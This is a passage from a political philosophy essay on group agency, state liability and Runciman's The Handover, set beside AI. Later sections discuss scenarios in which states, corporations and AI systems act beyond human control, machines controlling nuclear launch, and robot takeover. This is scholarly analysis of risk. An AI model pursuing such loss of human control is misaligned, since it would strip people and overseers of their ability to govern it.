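Carl Schmitt, a German lawyer, made the harshest case against independent associations. He joined the Nazi Party in May 1933, defended Hitler's murder of his opponents in 1934, and organised a conference in 1936 on removing Jewish influence from German law. The SS then attacked him as an opportunist and he lost his party offices, though he kept his professorship in Berlin until 1945. His book on Hobbes, *The Leviathan in the State Theory of Thomas Hobbes* (1938), is openly antisemitic and blames a line of Jewish thinkers, beginning with Spinoza, for the decline of Hobbes's state.

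According to Schmitt, Hobbes made a fatal concession when he allowed subjects to believe what they liked in private, as long as they conformed in public. Liberals later enlarged this private sphere into freedoms of conscience, speech and association. Churches, parties and trade unions, which Schmitt called indirect powers, then used these freedoms to organise, entered parliament and divided the state among themselves. In his view, they exercised the state's power without having to protect anyone or answer openly for their decisions.

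Schmitt described a form of capture that can happen. The clearest example, which he did not give, is the Nazi party. It used the Weimar Republic's elections, free press and freedom of assembly to gain power, and by 1932 it had a private army of several hundred thousand men. Hobbes's rule against private armies would have applied to the party but not to chapels or most unions. A state can therefore act on the danger Schmitt described without abolishing all its independent associations.

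The Nazis soon did abolish most of them in Germany, breaking up the trade unions in May 1933 and banning every other party by the middle of July. Few organisations were left that could shelter people or resist on their behalf. The churches kept some independence, and in 1941 the sermons of a Catholic bishop, Clemens von Galen, helped to make the government suspend its main programme for killing disabled people. The killing continued in other ways, but an isolated subject could not have achieved even this limited success. Tocqueville's argument fits these events much better than Schmitt's.

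### Who pays for what a state does?

When checks on the state fail, someone has to answer for what it has done. In a 1903 lecture, Maitland asked his audience to imagine they had lent money to a country called Nusquamia, or Nowhere. Nusquamia owed them the money, but he doubted that anyone could break this debt down into duties owed by particular living people.

Sean Fleming's *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020) is largely about how to draw up that list. On its Hobbesian account, a government borrows or fights in the state's name, and the subjects who authorised it bear the cost. This often looks unfair. In *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, Fleming asks why young Greeks should suffer for debts that earlier governments ran up, and why Iraqis had to pay for a war started by a dictator who terrorised them. In 2022, nearly nineteen years after Saddam Hussein fell, Iraq finished paying $52.4 billion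 in compensation for invading Kuwait. By then most Iraqis were too young to remember the invasion.

Fleming concedes that by the standards of personal morality this is guilt by association. He defends it as a political practice because treaties and loans would otherwise lapse with every change of government. But he drops Hobbes's absolute sovereignty, since a state that answered to nobody could have only weak obligations to anyone else. He explains in his reply to critics that authorisation in his theory is always partial, temporary and conditional. Crignon asks what is left of Hobbes after such changes. Fleming cheerfully admitted to Wessels that he was cherry-picking and pointed out that Hobbes had taken the idea of authorisation from his own opponents.

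Paying for an act is different from being guilty of it. Fleming gives the example of an estate agent who knowingly passes on forged documents while selling a client's house. Because the agent acted for him, the client has also passed on forged documents, but he did not intend to deceive anyone. Fleming argues that people can act through others but cannot intend through them. If a soldier murders a civilian, the state may therefore owe compensation, but only the soldier, and anyone who shared his intention, is guilty of murder.

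Fleming sets a low standard for which governments can bind their subjects. He counts a government as authorised if a substantial number of subjects accept it as legitimate, even if it is murderous, and he thinks Argentina's last military regime probably qualified. He reasons that if only decent governments could act for the state, no state would ever be responsible for an atrocity. This standard protects victims abroad, but it can make a government's own victims share the state's liability. An Iraqi whose family Saddam had persecuted would have to help pay for Saddam's war because enough other Iraqis had accepted him.

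People who were not yet born when the government acted cannot have accepted what it did. Fleming asked Wessels, who is Danish, why a Dane should bear obligations that Denmark took on before he was born. Fleming's own answer was that parents can authorise a government on behalf of their children, much as they can appoint a lawyer for them. This authorisation by fiction, as he calls it, creates only a presumption, which a later generation may reject if earlier governments took too little account of its interests. A treaty meant to last for ever is therefore only provisional, as John Stuart Mill also thought, because no one can see far enough ahead to make a permanent promise.

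A rule that let the children of a dictator's subjects refuse to repay his debts might restrain governments before they act, since banks would be more careful about lending to him. But it wouldn't help people who object when the money is borrowed. Under Hobbes's rules for assemblies, a company member who voted against a loan from an outsider owed the lender nothing, whereas citizens who vote against a government still have to pay its debts.

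## Can a group have aims that its members do not share?

When Hobbes asked who should repay a company's bad loan, he could always point to someone who had chosen to borrow the money. But some philosophers argue that a group can reach a decision that none of its members wants. If so, a corporation could be an agent in its own right, and people might have reason to fear it even if everyone who worked there meant well. If instead a corporation is only its members, there is no separate agent to fear, and anyone worried about corporate power should watch directors, shareholders and staff.

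### Four theories of the corporation

Lawyers have long disagreed about what a corporation is. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman describes the main theories in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026). They are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a shipping company borrows £1 million, and soon afterwards all its shareholders sell their shares and all its directors retire. Who owes the money?

On the aggregate theory, a company is a number of people who have agreed to act as one for convenience, and its name is shorthand for the contracts between them. Supporters have to explain why the lender can still collect when everyone who made the bargain has gone. They can answer that the newcomers took over the old contracts when they bought the shares.

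The fiction theory holds that the indebted company is a person only because the law pretends it is. The US Supreme Court took this view in 1819, when it described a corporation as an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". The concession theory holds that the company gets its powers from the state, which has allowed it to borrow in its own name. The two theories are compatible, and Hobbes came close to holding both.

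Realists such as Gierke think the law merely recognises a group that already exists and has its own interests. Chesterman observes that realism appeals more to theorists and sociologists than to judges and legislators, and that in practice the state still decides which groups become legal persons. Judges have seldom needed to choose between the theories. The philosopher John Dewey complained in 1926 that such theories had sometimes made cases harder to decide.

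A group's legal status does not tell us whether it has aims. New Zealand has made a river a legal person although it has no aims, and a gang of thieves can plan a robbery without any legal status. Realists therefore need to base their case on how groups make decisions. Peter French, a philosopher who argued in 1979 that corporations are moral persons, pointed to what he called their internal decision structure. As *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains, this consists of an organisational chart and a set of rules, which together turn the intentions and acts of separate people into a corporate decision. A sceptic could accept this and still say that the decision is just what the people at the top of the chart wanted.

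### A pay cut that nobody wants

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit try to answer this sceptic by arguing that some groups are agents over and above the people who compose them. On their definition, an agent has beliefs and goals and can act on the two together. For example, a woman who wants tea and believes there is some in the kitchen goes to the kitchen. An agent must also keep its beliefs and goals fairly consistent, or nobody could make sense of what it did.

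The philosopher Anthony Quinton argued in the 1970s that we speak of groups as having aims and views only as a metaphor. He thought that saying the working class is determined to resist laws against trade unions just means that all or most workers are. On his account, a group could never hold a view that all its members reject.

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, gives an example of a group that does. The workers in a company own it and make its decisions together, as a board would. They have to decide whether to give up a pay rise and spend the money on protection against electric shocks. They have agreed to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and they can all bear the loss. With three workers, the votes might look like this:

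| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measure work? | Can we bear the loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker B | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker C | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | yes, 2 to 1 | no, 3 to 0 |

Each worker is consistent, because each rejects one of the three premises and therefore the conclusion. But a majority accepts each premise and everyone rejects the conclusion, so the group's views taken together are inconsistent. If the chairwoman holds a vote only on the conclusion, the workers keep their pay rise. If she holds a vote on each premise and derives the conclusion from the results, she will announce that they have decided to give up the pay rise, although none of them thinks they should.

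Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. He generalised it from a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had found in courts with several judges. A group can follow its members' views on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can stay consistent and sometimes overrule them.

Requiring a larger majority does not solve the problem. If five workers vote on five premises and each rejects a different one, every premise passes by four votes to one, yet nobody accepts the conclusion. Requiring unanimity would solve it, but the group would then often be unable to decide anything.

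In 2002 List and Pettit proved a more general result. Suppose a voting rule allows members to hold any consistent views, counts their votes equally, and settles every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question. If the questions are logically connected, as the workers' are, some combinations of votes will leave the group with inconsistent or incomplete views.

The dilemma can also arise over several months, without anyone voting on premises. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it must decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for defence by cutting other spending, another would cut defence to pay for the rest, and a third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's view is consistent, but different majorities oppose higher taxes, support more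 defence spending and support more spending on everything else. If the party adopted all three policies, voters would laugh at it, so it usually has to let its earlier decisions settle the later one. An opinion poll might find the same three majorities among the public, but nobody would accuse the public of breaking a commitment.

### What does the example prove?

A group can sometimes be consistent without adopting a view that no member holds. The workers could drop a premise by recording that the danger was not serious. They could then consistently keep their pay rise, and the group's views would match B's exactly. A group has to adopt a view that no member holds only if it also wants to stand by the majority's view on each premise.

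Pettit accepts that groups sometimes reverse earlier judgements, but he argues that a group that did so every time would lose all credibility. This is a good reply for groups that deal with outsiders. If the workers have already told a safety inspector that the danger is serious, they can hardly tell him the opposite just because they have since learned what the protection would cost.

It is less clear that the workers' company has an aim of its own. A, B and C disagree about the facts, but presumably they all want safety and decent pay. Pettit extends his argument from judgements to intentions. When the chairwoman announces the result, the group intends to give up the pay rise before any member intends to, and the members form their own intentions because of the announcement. But the group's intention still serves purposes that all the members share. The company would have a lasting aim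 of its own only if its rules kept producing such decisions after its members had stopped wanting what the rules were meant to achieve.

Three workers could change the rules at their next meeting, but in a large company most people never vote on anything. Pettit counts them as endorsing a decision if they could object or leave and do not. By this standard, thousands of people could carry on with work whose purpose none would have chosen, because each would stand to lose a lot by objecting alone. It seems quite possible that an organisation like this could have lasting aims that nobody shares. But this is because people find its rules hard to change, which the voting example does not show.

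Members can also stop the group from having a mind of its own by voting dishonestly. A thinks the danger is serious, but he opposes giving up his pay rise. If he guesses how the others will vote, he can say that the danger is not serious. That premise then fails by two votes to one, and he keeps the rise. B and C could do the same with other premises. The company would then do what its members wanted, but for reasons most of them thought false. Its independence therefore depends on members voting honestly or not knowing how the others will vote.

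Pettit accepts that if we copied every member's judgements and their willingness to follow the procedure, we would also have copied the group's judgements, so none of this requires a mysterious collective spirit. He calls groups persons only of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic" kind, because they have no senses or feelings and form views only on matters that concern their purpose. He also thinks the individual always has priority. In the pay cut example, A still has to decide for himself whether to go along with the cut or look for another job.

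Some researchers think the dilemma does not reveal even this modest kind of group mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of whether the dilemma commits social scientists to believing in group minds. The test found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, only a hint that we expect a different sort of rationality from a voting system than from a person. On this view, the dilemma matters to people who design institutions, but it is not evidence of what exists. The workers' company does have an official decision that no worker supports, which Quinton's account cannot explain. But someone can accept the whole table without believing in group agents if they deny that an official decision is a belief or an intention.

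### Can a group know more than its members?

A group could differ from its members in ability as well as in its conclusions. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet gave a reason to think that large groups can be much better judges than their members. His jury theorem assumes that voters choose honestly between two answers, one of which is right, and that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right. It also assumes that the voters' errors are independent, so that one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely.

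Under these conditions, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If 101 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are. The chance of this is the sum, for every k from 51 to 101, of

C(101, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(101 − k),

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. It comes to about 84 per cent. With 1,001 voters, it is more than 99.9 per cent. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, the theorem works in reverse, and the majority of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time.

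Shared errors limit what a group can gain from its size. Suppose that on one question in five, all the voters believe the same false report and get the answer wrong. If each is right 55 per cent of the time overall, each must be right about 69 per cent of the time on the other questions. A majority vote among 101 such voters will get nearly all of those other questions right, so it will be right about 80 per cent of the time overall. Even a million voters could not exceed 80 per cent. People who work for the same company read the same reports and often want to please the same boss, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

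The theorem also applies to the workers' vote. Suppose that there are 101 workers, that all three premises are true, and that each worker has an independent 55 per cent chance of being right about each one. The chance that a particular worker accepts all three is only 17 per cent, so a direct vote will almost certainly go against the safety measure. If the workers vote on each premise separately, the company will approve the measure about 60 per cent of the time, and it will be right to do so even though most of its members oppose it. But if one of the premises is false, the company will mistakenly approve the measure about 11 per cent of the time, whereas a direct vote would almost never do so.

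This at least partly answers a question that the legal scholar Vesselin Paskalev (2011) raises in *Leviathans Welcome!*, his review of List and Pettit's book. Paskalev accepts most of their argument but wonders why groups should have minds of their own at all, and whether we should fight group agency instead of fostering it. We might want it because groups that reason from premises can sometimes discover things their members would miss. But this would make a group more capable without improving its aims.

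### Do we need groups to explain what they do?

Paskalev also wished that List and Pettit had examined an actual group and shown that it was an agent. The complaint is fair, since their best-known example is imaginary. In *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, Irina Spiegel (2026) contrasts their theory with an account of shared intention that draws on the work of the experimental psychologist Michael Tomasello.

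In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) also argues that we cannot make sense of how some organisations behave unless we treat them as agents. Economists already treat firms as agents that maximise profit, and political scientists modelled the Cold War as a game between two players, the United States and the Soviet Union. If we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without supposing that it has some property, we have a provisional reason to think that it has it. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same sort of reason.

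Predictions of this kind often require no knowledge of the staff. When the price of oil rises, an economist can predict that a chain of petrol stations will charge more, and she would predict the same if its whole management were replaced.

But a firm can look as if it has an aim when it has none. The economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950 that firms go out of business if they fail to cover their costs, so the survivors tend to look like firms that set out to make a profit, even if they only copied other firms or were lucky. We can also predict a good deal about crowds, such as when a motorway will jam, without treating the drivers as an agent. List agrees that random collections of people are not agents, and says the same of workers on strike, because in his view we gain nothing by treating them as one.

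The East India Company does not fit the argument well either. Its directors complained about the cost of war while its governor-general, Wellesley, went on conquering. Anyone who treated the Company as a single agent that wanted to save money would have predicted its actions in India very badly, and would have done better to learn about Wellesley.

This suggests a practical test. If an organisation would do the same thing whoever worked there, we do better to treat the organisation itself as the agent. If its behaviour changes with the person in charge, we should worry about that person. Most large organisations probably pass the test for only some of their behaviour. Paskalev quotes List and Pettit as saying in 2011 that the autonomy of groups is "epistemological rather than ontological", meaning that it concerns how we understand groups, not what they are made of. In 2021 List went further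 and wrote that an entity we can successfully interpret as an agent is probably one in fact. The test supports only the earlier claim, but that is enough to show that replacing people will not always remove the danger.

### Group agents and AI systems

List thinks that group agents and AI systems have a great deal in common, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals and can do serious harm. He suggests that groups are a special case of artificial intelligence, in which the hardware is social instead of electronic. He reasons that agency depends on how a system works, whatever its parts are, so an agent could be made of biological cells, electronic circuits or an organised set of people.

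Being an agent in this sense does not take much. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) points out that many AI systems seem to qualify immediately, and that List and Pettit's standard example is a simple robot. Showing that something is an agent therefore does not show that it is intelligent or has any moral sense.

List also draws an important distinction between groups, which consist of people, and AI systems, which people usually only design and switch on. If all the staff of a company stopped work, the company could do nothing, but an AI system could keep running after its designers had gone home. Quinton's objection that a company's intentions are really those of its members therefore has no force against AI systems, which have no members. In this respect, AI systems are clearer examples of separate agents than corporations are.

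Chesterman thinks the comparison fails for a related reason. He argues that we can ultimately trace a corporation's decisions to human agents and shareholders, whereas an AI system's actions may be opaque even to the people who made it. He is right that an investigator could ask A, B and C how they voted. But she would trace the pay cut to three people who all opposed it, so she could find the people behind a decision without finding anyone who wanted it.

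The same problem arises when an organisation causes a disaster. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. List, who takes the case from Pettit, thinks we should sometimes hold the company itself responsible. For that, it would have to be able to make moral judgements, have the information to make them, and control its actions. He proposes that regulators let powerful organisations operate in high-stakes settings only if they meet these conditions. AI systems would have to meet them too, unless people or companies had agreed to take full responsibility for what the systems did.

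*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring AI systems to be moral is too onerous, because making them moral is technically very difficult and there are other ways to check their quality. It adds that an agreement to take on liability can plausibly fill the gap only if we already have a separate reason to hold the group that signs it responsible. This seems right, because a company that signs such an agreement has promised to pay but may have had no more control over the accident than anyone else.

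*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that AI systems could have free will for much the same reasons as well-organised corporations. At the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), the philosopher Kendy Hess lectured on organisational structure as a kind of AI technology, and David Storrs-Fox asked whether a group of humans and AI systems could deserve blame. The jury theorem's assumption of independent errors is harder to satisfy in such mixed groups. If 101 employees all consult the same AI system and vote as it advises, their majority will be right exactly as often as the system is.

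## What does Runciman argue in The Handover?

In *The Handover*, Runciman argues that states and corporations are powerful because they can act, and that they can do this without being cleverer than the people in them. His comparison of them with AI does not depend on whether groups have minds. He thinks people have been building such artificial agents since the seventeenth century, that these agents have already transformed human life once, and that AI is arriving in a world they run.

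### Action without intelligence

Runciman begins with an exercise from management training courses. A group has to cross a carpet, which stands for a river full of sharks, by stepping on a few pieces of paper. Nobody can cross alone, so the members have to help each other from one piece to the next and agree on a plan. In Runciman's terms, they need a collective body and a collective mind. Other groups have only one of these. Mathematicians who solve a problem together pool only their thinking. The migrant labourers who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar supplied the strength, while other people made the decisions.

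Runciman then asks what sort of thing Hobbes's state is. Hobbes called it an automaton, but it is not quite a robot, because nobody can touch it. It might be more like an algorithm, a procedure for producing a particular result. As a recipe produces dinner, the state would produce safer and healthier people. The comparison is flawed because a recipe, unlike a state, cannot force anyone to follow it.

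George Dyson gave a more ambitious answer, distributed intelligence, in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997). He compared Hobbes's state to the computer networks then taking shape, whereas the designers of twentieth-century computers had imagined a separate machine that thinks for itself. Runciman updates the comparison by describing the state as an artificial neural network, in which institutions connect people's thoughts and produce something that none of them could think alone.

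Runciman rejects the idea that Hobbes thought of the state as a brain, and his best evidence is Hobbes's preference for monarchy. Hobbes knew that a royal family could produce a fool, but he thought a foolish king was better than an endless fight over who should rule. If he had thought of the state as a brain, he would surely have worried more about how intelligent the king was.

Chapter 25 of *Leviathan* fits Runciman's reading better than Dyson's. Dyson could have found some support in Hobbes's claim there that a ruler does best with the help of many counsellors, but Hobbes wants the ruler to hear each of them separately. The counsellors add to what the ruler knows, and the ruler still does the thinking. Hobbes compares such a ruler to a tennis player with good partners placed around the court, and a ruler who has to follow an assembly to a player whom others carry to the ball in a wheelbarrow.

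*Cyborgs Old & New*, Smith's mostly favourable review, blurs this distinction by crediting Hobbes with seeing the state as a vast non-human intelligence. Runciman was also less careful when the journalist Helen Lewis interviewed him in November 2023. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, he claims that the first line of *Leviathan* calls the state a robot, and that Hobbes calls it a decision-making machine. The first line is about nature as God's art, and the book makes neither claim.

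Runciman is more hopeful than Hobbes about what some groups can know. Bryan Appleyard's review, *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023), quotes him as suggesting, with Condorcet in mind, that a well-run democracy might achieve a collective intelligence that Hobbes's state never could. Runciman therefore thinks a state can be powerful without thinking, but he doesn't rule out that one could learn to think.

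In *David Runciman's armchair politics*, a hostile review in the *New Statesman*, Eagleton (2023) complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and uses it to mean "collective". But in the passages Eagleton quotes, Runciman compares crowds to groups of animals and rainstorms, which form and disperse naturally, so he evidently does not think that every group is artificial. Eagleton's objection to the word "inhuman" is stronger. If any organisation with impersonal rules is inhuman, attempts to make the state more responsive to people's needs look hopeless before anyone has tried them.

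### Could anyone copy Rome?

Runciman does not count ancient Rome or the Catholic Church as artificial agents of the same kind as modern states, even though both had the power to act on a large scale, because people found it very hard to transplant premodern institutions. The modern state and the modern corporation have a blueprint that works in very different places, whoever the staff are. He gives the example of Denmark and South Korea, which are different in most ways but must share something that makes them both so prosperous.

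Eagleton objects that feudalism also spread across much of the world, and that modern states are less alike than Runciman supposes. To understand how Britain differs from Bolivia, we would have to study the conquests and revolutions that formed them. Eagleton could have found closer examples of premodern copying in towns that Hobbes would have called corporations. In the first century, the Romans gave towns in southern Spain charters with nearly identical wording, several of which survive on bronze tablets. Medieval rulers gave the laws of Magdeburg to hundreds of towns in central and eastern Europe.

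Runciman could reply that the Romans copied towns but never Rome itself. They did not help their neighbours set up rival republics, whereas modern states have multiplied as independent powers. The United Nations grew from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now. This difference is real, but it shows only that people can copy the form of a state. Liberia modelled its 1847 constitution on that of the United States, and the two countries have had very different histories. Runciman concedes that copying a state is harder than it looks, which weakens his claim that the blueprint works regardless of the people and the place.

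### The First Singularity

Runciman calls the transformation that followed the spread of states and corporations the First Singularity. Economies barely grew for thousands of years, then grew rapidly in the past two centuries. Life expectancy more than doubled, and education and leisure spread far beyond the elite. Futurists use "the Singularity" for a coming moment when AI changes the human condition altogether. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, trace current debates about it to the science fiction of Vernor Vinge, who wrote about it in 1993, and think it a scandal that the idea still has so much influence. Runciman keeps the idea, but in his account an AI transformation would be the Second Singularity.

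Runciman writes that states and corporations also brought world wars, colonial exploitation and environmental damage on a scale that was impossible before. He adds that if nuclear war or the exhaustion of natural resources ends the world, states and corporations will have done it.

The comparison with AI depends on whether states and corporations caused the rise in wealth. If they spread while something else was making people rich, then there is no historical example of artificial agents remaking human life. In the book, Runciman is cautious, writing only that states and corporations "facilitated" the change, and he mentions other names for it, including the scientific revolution, capitalism and luck. He was bolder with Lewis, telling her that a powerful state combined with powerful corporations usually triggers extraordinary growth.

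Corporations did not trigger growth in Britain, the first industrial country. From 1720 to 1825 the Bubble Act made it hard to form a joint-stock company without permission from the crown or Parliament, and most businesses could not incorporate cheaply until 1844. By then the Industrial Revolution was well advanced. Families and partnerships owned most of the cotton mills and ironworks, though corporations built canals, docks and railways. Corporations mattered more later in the century, when heavy industry needed more capital than a few partners could raise.

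States have a better claim to have caused economic growth, but the evidence is mixed. Growth needs someone to enforce contracts and keep the peace. Yet Qing China had a large state whose officials qualified by examination, and it did not industrialise. Wealth also pays for stronger states, so causation can run the other way. Britain, for example, made schooling compulsory only in 1880, when it was already rich.

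Korea is the nearest thing to an experiment. The two halves shared a language and a history when the Allies divided the country in 1945. Income per head in the South is now more than twenty times that of the North, so their governments must have made an enormous difference. But North Korea is also a modern state, with ministries, a huge army and an economic plan, so having such a state is not enough to make a country rich. The South also let private companies grow very large, which supports Runciman's remark to Lewis about states and corporations working together.

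States deserve the most credit for the rise in life expectancy. To wipe out smallpox by the late 1970s, governments had to find outbreaks in remote villages and vaccinate the people around them, which no individual could have done. Overall, "facilitated" seems about right as a description of what states did, and of what corporations did from the middle of the nineteenth century.

### Who handed over control?

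Runciman's subtitle is *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*. Eagleton asks whether "we" includes the millions of Indians who died under British colonial rule, the West Africans whom France subjugated, or the Native Americans whom settlers massacred. He calls the process "not a handover, but a smash-and-grab". A *Merion West* review similarly complains that Runciman's "we" leaves out profit and class domination.

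This criticism is largely right. Runciman mentions colonial exploitation, but as one of the horrors that states and corporations can unleash "when they go wrong". But when the East India Company taxed Bengal to pay for further conquests, it was working much as many of its shareholders had hoped. The people of Bengal had not built the company or agreed to it, and it protected them badly.

Steve Donoghue, in Open Letters Review's *The Handover by David Runciman*, goes further and denies that people ever created states or corporations as tools for making life better. He thinks power shapes states and profit shapes corporations. But many corporations have served both private profit and a public purpose. In 1785, the Massachusetts legislature wanted a bridge between Boston and Charlestown, so it chartered a company whose investors wanted the tolls. The bridge made life more convenient even for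 people who owned no shares, though they had to pay to cross it.

### OpenAI, Facebook and the bomb

In his conversation with Lewis, Runciman applied the argument to recent events. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. The company had begun as a non-profit, and its board of only six directors had a duty to its mission rather than to its investors. Microsoft, one of the biggest investors, heard the news a minute before the announcement. Altman lost his job, however clever he was, because other people had a majority on the board. Runciman said it was a bit like ChatGPT firing Altman. His point was that organisations stand between clever people and clever machines, and that their internal structures matter as much as the algorithms.

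Altman had his job back within five days, after more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to hire them. The rules allowed the board to dismiss him, but the board couldn't keep the company running without its staff. Lewis and Runciman were speaking before this was clear. The outcome supports Runciman's view that we pay too little attention to how companies work, but the formal structure he emphasised mattered less than the people and money the company depended on.

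Runciman told Lewis that even the most powerful companies lack an army and a currency, which states have kept for themselves. In 2019 Facebook announced Libra, a digital currency for worldwide use. The project lasted more than two years, though Runciman said the US Treasury killed it immediately. Visa, Mastercard and several other partners withdrew within months. The remaining partners renamed the project Diem and scaled it back, then sold its assets in January 2022 after failing to win over US regulators.

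Runciman is right about the result, but Hobbes would not have considered currency as important as an army. In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that a sovereign can give away the power to coin money and still protect his subjects, but one who gives away command of the militia can no longer enforce the law. To launch Libra, Facebook needed permission from regulators and support from partners who feared those regulators. Libra's failure therefore shows that a state can stop a company that needs its approval, but not whether it could stop one that doesn't.

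Runciman also discusses AI, climate change, nuclear war, and diseases released deliberately or by accident. These are the four dangers that most worry people who study existential risk, by which he means threats that could end everything. He argues that states and corporations control all four, so if AI destroys us, it will be because we lost control of those older machines.

Runciman thinks people neglect nuclear war. A leader's order has no effect unless a large organisation turns it into a launch, but people imagine that a mad leader would start the war. Runciman would therefore change the organisation as well as elect better leaders. He worries that states will instead remove people from it. He compares nuclear deterrence to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel can win, because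 his opponent has to swerve or die. A state that lets a machine launch its missiles is like that driver, and if both states do so, neither can back down.

In 2023 Runciman described China and the United States as already in an arms race of this kind. A year later, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nobody can enforce the agreement, but it suggests that both governments saw the danger.

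An episode from nuclear history also poses a problem for Runciman's claim that a modern state works regardless of who staffs it. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided the system was wrong and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Another officer might have passed on the warning, leaving them only minutes to decide whether to believe it.

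### Competing for AI or joining it

Runciman describes two ways states, corporations and AI might interact. In the first, states and corporations compete to control AI. China, the United States, the European Union and India are taking different approaches, but all use state and corporate power to try to shape the future. Runciman asks whether AI will help or hinder them.

In the second, they stop competing and cooperate with AI, leaving people out. He argues that states, corporations and AI systems are all inhuman, and may have more in common with one another than with us. He wonders who would rescue us if the power of the state joined the power of the computer in a way nobody could control, and thinks this may already be happening.

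Having something in common does not give agents a reason to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union were both modern states, and they spent forty years preparing to destroy each other. A better reason to fear the second scenario is that states have always needed people as taxpayers and soldiers, and corporations have always needed them as workers and customers. Runciman touches on this when he writes that states and corporations have so far been unable to escape entirely from their human make-up, and that thinking machines may change that.

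Donoghue thinks the book's comparison fails because AI can run without the people who made it, as List also observed. The difference is real, but it makes Runciman's second scenario more worrying, because states and corporations could use AI in place of human workers. OpenAI's employees were able to reverse their board's decision by threatening to leave. Their threat would have been much weaker if AI systems had been doing most of their work.

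There is some evidence of states starting to use AI in this way. Dunn (2026) reports in *The silent coup* that an act of the British parliament contains text from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to use AI to write laws. British officials working on AI in government believed Britain had already done so, but decided not to tell the public. This falls well short of Runciman's scenario, because people chose to use the system and Parliament passed the act, but voters cannot object to the practice if they do not know about it.

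Farrell and Shalizi reject the idea that more advanced AI will give us a bureaucracy without people. They may be right, but people could lose influence even if AI replaced only some officials. For example, a government that replaced half its clerks with AI systems would have less to fear from a strike by the other half.

### Which side are we supposed to take?

Runciman concludes that it is too late simply to prefer the human to the artificial, because artificial agents have shaped us for centuries and people on their own will be "relatively powerless". He argues that we have to choose the kind of artificiality we can live with, and suggests asking which of these agents "gives us the best chance of still being us". This leaves open what counts as "us", since he also argues that states and corporations have already changed what we are.

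Elsewhere in the book, Runciman writes that existential risk makes it hard to deny that humanity's survival depends on what people do (quoted in Engelsberg Ideas). This seems to contradict what he says about our powerlessness, unless he means that people can still affect the future, but only through organisations. As Smith puts it, humanity is not a coherent political actor, so it cannot face AI as a single opponent.

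In practice, Runciman sides with the liberal democratic state. *Merion West* reads the book as a plea for such states to discipline the people who control technology. Runciman told Lewis that whether AI does good or harm depends on how we design the institutions that control it, and he compared this to climate change. He said, though he was unsure of the figure, that 100 corporations are directly or indirectly responsible for about 70 per cent of carbon emissions, and he thinks changing them would be easier than changing everyone's habits. But most of the emissions in such estimates come from customers burning the coal, oil and gas that these companies sell. A law that made the companies sell less would therefore also change their customers' habits, and voters would notice the change.

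Smith agrees that we need states and corporations to restrain AI, but points out that both already use it in ways that reduce people's freedom, so they would need reform before anyone could rely on them. According to Eagleton, Runciman sees two ways to improve the state's decisions. The state could give AI more political power, which would produce better answers but make government less accountable and less humane. It could also involve the public more, which would make government more accountable and humane but produce worse answers.

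Eagleton doubts that public involvement must produce worse answers. Before the invasion of Iraq, much of the British public did not believe that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and they were right. Runciman accepts this but replies that nobody could reduce the war's wider consequences to the sort of factual question that crowds answer well. That is true, but it does not show that ministers judged those consequences any better.

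Runciman has held the core of this view since at least January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when he told the podcast host Azeem Azhar that corporations and states were artificial decision-making machines (Metacast's *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*, 2020). There is no clear sign that he has changed his mind since *The Handover*. The latest essays on his contributor page, London Review of Books' *David Runciman*, are about Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025 and Tony Blair's book on leadership. In the podcast series *Thinking About Thinking Machines*, he turns to science fiction and asks what it would mean for a robot to "wake up". His argument about states and corporations doesn't depend on the answer, because he thinks they became powerful without waking up.

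## How alike are the control of corporations and the control of AI?

Several writers compared corporations with AI before Runciman did, mainly to warn people about corporations. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, thought there was very little risk of intelligent robots taking over the world. He was more worried about corporations, which he described as artificial agents that already control much of the world's wealth and influence the laws that govern them. He thought people faced subjugation, much as dairy cows do, rather than extinction, but could still avoid being subjugated.

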